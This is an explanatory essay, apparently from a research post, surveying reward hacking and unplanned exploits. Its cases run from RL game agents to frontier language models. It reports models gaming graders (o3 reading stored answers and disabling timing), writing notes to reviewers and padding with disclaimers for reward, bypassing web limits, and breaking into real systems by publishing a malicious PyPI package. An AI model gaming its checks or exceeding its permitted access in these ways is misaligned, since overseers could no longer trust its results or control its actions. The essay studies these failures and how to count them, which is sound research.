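The cloud-scheduling exploit is one of many reported cases in which an AI system found a strategy that nobody had planned for. A few of these strategies look narrow, but most were easy to carry out, even though they surprised people. We also can't tell from these cases what share of exploits training misses, because people can't report exploits they haven't found.

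*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from across machine learning, 16 of them in new accounts by the scientists involved. Some are discoveries, such as new Go strategies, and most of the rest are exploits. Few of the accounts record how long training took. The descriptions are usually detailed enough to judge only two of the four senses of "sharp": whether the exploit needed precise actions, and whether the policy rarely produced it at the start of training.

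### Two exploits with recorded training times

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. The agents got no reward for touching objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were using the objects to protect themselves. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb ramps into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders later learned to lock the ramps in place. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the shelter. Surfing worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground.

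An untrained policy would almost never surf on a box. But the seekers could already climb ramps before they learned to surf, and many slightly different movements would probably have worked. The exploit was therefore rare at the start and needed only moderate precision. A run that stopped at 300 million episodes would have shown no surfing, and a developer might have concluded that training doesn't find this kind of physics bug. Baker and colleagues found that the scale of training was critical to getting through these stages.

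The hiders found a more precise exploit. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle, which forced the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

The Q\*bert bug is a better candidate for a narrow optimum. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz et al., 2018) used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games. This method plays the game with randomly altered copies of a network, then moves the network's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. Of three five-hour runs on Q\*bert, one found a bug in the game and averaged about 263,000 points, while the other two averaged about 17,000 and 5,000.

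The network that found the bug couldn't use it reliably. With the same weights but different starting conditions, 22 of 30 evaluation games ended in a low score. The average and spread of the scores are roughly consistent with the other eight games earning nearly a million points each. The frequent failures suggest that the exploit needed precise timing, although some starts may not have led to the bug.

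This case weakens the claim that an imprecise policy gets nothing from a narrow peak. The network missed the peak in almost three-quarters of its games, yet its average score was about 16 times that of the next best run. If a peak is high enough, training can favour a policy that hits it only occasionally. Evolution strategies may also have helped, because they add noise to the weights instead of to each move. A network that happens to find an exact sequence can then repeat it without random changes to its moves disrupting it.

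### Exploits that were easy to carry out

Many of the best-known exploits needed little precision. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent never finished the race but scored about 20% higher than human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The circling took some timing, but an agent that drives at random also hits targets now and then, so training could reinforce hitting them from the beginning.

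Dharna and colleagues describe two exploits in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. In one, agents that earned reward for damaging enemies let the enemies' shields recover so they could damage them again. In the other, agents left the area that the training software controlled, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well enough to earn the reward. Spectral bias shouldn't delay learning to leave this area, because leaving requires almost the same behaviour in every situation. There are also many routes out.

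An agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens, which was meant to make it explore. Instead, it stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

### Exploits that depended on the starting policy

In one task in the game NetHack, the agent must reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9 of a randomly generated dungeon. Researchers trained an agent with extra rewards based on a language model's judgment of what looked like progress. The agent achieved a 40% success rate without ever leaving the first level. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. Every monster then changed its appearance at each step, and when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, the software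 recorded a success.

Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had missed this exploit. The researchers suspected that the extra rewards led the agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. The exploit takes several steps, but none needs to be exact, and after eating the mold the agent mostly has to wait. So the earlier algorithms probably missed it because they rarely or never tried it.

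In Minecraft, researchers first trained a network to imitate people in online videos and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Because of a glitch in the game, a player who clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough would see the item appear in the inventory without having made it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The network learned this trick, and the researchers think this is the main reason it failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games did not have this problem, probably because it was already more likely to make basic items properly.

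The trick was also a poor way to maximize the proxy reward, because later rewards required real items and an agent that played properly could earn much more in total. The policy settled on a mediocre exploit and missed the honest strategy. In this case the amortization gap consisted of missing skill, contrary to the smoothness argument's conclusion that trained policies miss exploits.

### A high-frequency exploit learned by gradient descent

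One case is directly relevant to spectral bias. Researchers used CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image, to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, with a penalty for any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction. A plain map can't show all the detail in a photograph, so the first network encoded the detail in the map as a nearly invisible high-frequency pattern. In one example, black dots on a white roof appeared as flat grey on the map and then returned in the reconstruction.

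To read the pattern, the second network had to produce quite different photographs from maps that look the same to a person. Spectral bias is supposed to make functions that change this sharply with their input hard to learn, though this one may be less abrupt than it looks, because tiny changes in thousands of pixels can add up to a strong signal. The error could be traced back through both networks, so gradient descent had a slope to follow from the start, and the networks didn't have to find the trick by chance, as a policy in reinforcement learning would.

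The table sorts the main cases. Its entries are judgments based on the case descriptions, since nobody varied the actions to measure how wide each reward peak was.

| Exploit | Method | Precise actions? | Rare at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfing on a box | Reinforcement learning | Moderately | Yes |
| Pushing ramps through a wall | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Probably |
| Q\*bert bug | Evolution strategies | Probably | Probably |
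| Circling for targets | Reinforcement learning | Slightly | Probably not |
| Leaving the StarCraft battlefield | Reinforcement learning | No | Probably not |
| Watching flowers | Reinforcement learning | No | No |
| Hallucinating the Oracle | Reinforcement learning with a language model's guidance | No | Yes |
| Items that were never made | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Moderately | Depended on the imitation |
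| Hiding a photograph in a map | Gradient descent without sampling | Sharp in the input instead | Does not apply |

Some of the most exact exploits in the collection came from search over programs or circuits, not from a trained policy. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose programs and keeps those that score best. One of its programs found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make the task easier. In an older experiment, an evolutionary search was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, but it built a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. These cases fit the view that direct optimization reaches narrower targets than trained policies do, although a trained network wrote the FunSearch program.

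### Loopholes in frontier models' tests and training

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, gave some of the first detailed figures on how often a leading language model uses exploits. An early version of OpenAI's o3 used them in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it used them in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function may have prompted o3 to look for ways around it, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software differed.

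In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked back through the functions that had called it, found the answer that the grader had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to measure the running time. The exploit is narrow in the sense that a random change to the code would probably break it. But o3 routinely writes exact code, so it had little trouble with a level of precision that would defeat a noisy robot.

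In another task, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit instilled by training. A policy can't have memorized a route to a file that doesn't exist, so this is further evidence that models learn a general tendency to look for exploits. o3 also received no reward from METR's scores, so they show how it behaved after training but not which exploits had earned reward during training.

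Newer models still hack their rewards. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point to reward hacking in the model cards (the reports developers publish with each new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. They add that exploits have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the fullest account a developer has given of loopholes in its own training. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic could resume from a version that hadn't yet learned this, so the model learned it within those three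 days. Many different disclaimers would presumably have earned the reward, so this exploit was broad.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The share with loopholes a model could exploit could be smaller, because not every broken task can be exploited, or larger, because the checks missed some flawed environments. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

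### Unplanned routes that training may never have rewarded

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

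These cases show models taking unplanned routes, but they don't show that training had rewarded those routes. A model that has learned to keep trying after an obstacle could come up with a link shortener on the spot, much as the agents in the Wordle tests found solution files they had never seen.

A more serious case had many more steps. In September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. It needed an email account, failed to obtain a phone number to register one, and then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Training had very probably never rewarded this exact sequence, but the model could still find it by choosing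 each step after seeing the result of the last.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, its tendency to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding this reasoning.

There is still some evidence of an indirect link, in that rewarding simple exploits can make a model more willing to take harmful routes that it was never rewarded for. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments known to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training misbehaved less.

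The behaviour was not rare once a model was in the right situation. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic had not foreseen the incident because it had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

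### Counting the exploits that nobody found

Published exploits show that training can find some unusual solutions, but they don't show how many it misses, which is what the smoothness argument is about. If researchers published 30 exploits from a group of training environments, training might have found every loophole or only 30 of 1,000.

People usually discover that a policy has missed an exploit only when something else finds it. Nobody could have known that the earlier NetHack algorithms had missed the hallucination trick until a later agent used it. Researchers found KataGo's blind spot by training an adversary to look for one.

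The measured rate of unsanctioned actions depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval roughly 11% to 35%). The first three of the September incidents came from six runs, which Anthropic found among about 141,000 in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. The company found a seventh run later, while gathering transcripts for an outside review. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but most of those transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity. The two investigations may also have used different thresholds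 for counting an action, and none of the three rates measures the share of available exploits that the models used.

A better denominator would be a list of the loopholes that existed. Researchers could save the environments and grader from a finished training run, then search them for exploits with every strong method available, such as adversarial training, automated program testing, and newer models told to cheat. For each loophole they found, they would record its reward, its width and how often the starting policy produced it, then check the training logs to see whether the policy had used it. If the policy had missed a much larger share of the narrow loopholes than of the broad ones, even among loopholes that the starting policy produced equally often, that would be real support for the smoothness argument.

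EleutherAI has run a similar small-scale test on two finished models, using 13 kinds of exploit that were absent from their fine-tuning. Both found about 35% of the exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, one model used exploits in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. Researchers can count the misses because the exploits are known, but the test covers only exploits that people had already thought of.

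A census would miss some loopholes too, but we can estimate how many by comparing two independent searches. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. In one set of runs, METR found three cases of reward hacking by looking for unusually high scores and four by having a language model read the transcripts. Both searches found two of the same cases. The standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five that METR found. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, and it will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

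Anthropic's 80 exploitable environments could provide a first figure of this kind. Monitoring caught models exploiting some of them during real training runs, and reviewers identified others by inspection. The share identified by inspection would be a rough upper limit on the share of these known loopholes that models didn't exploit in training, since monitoring may have missed some exploits.
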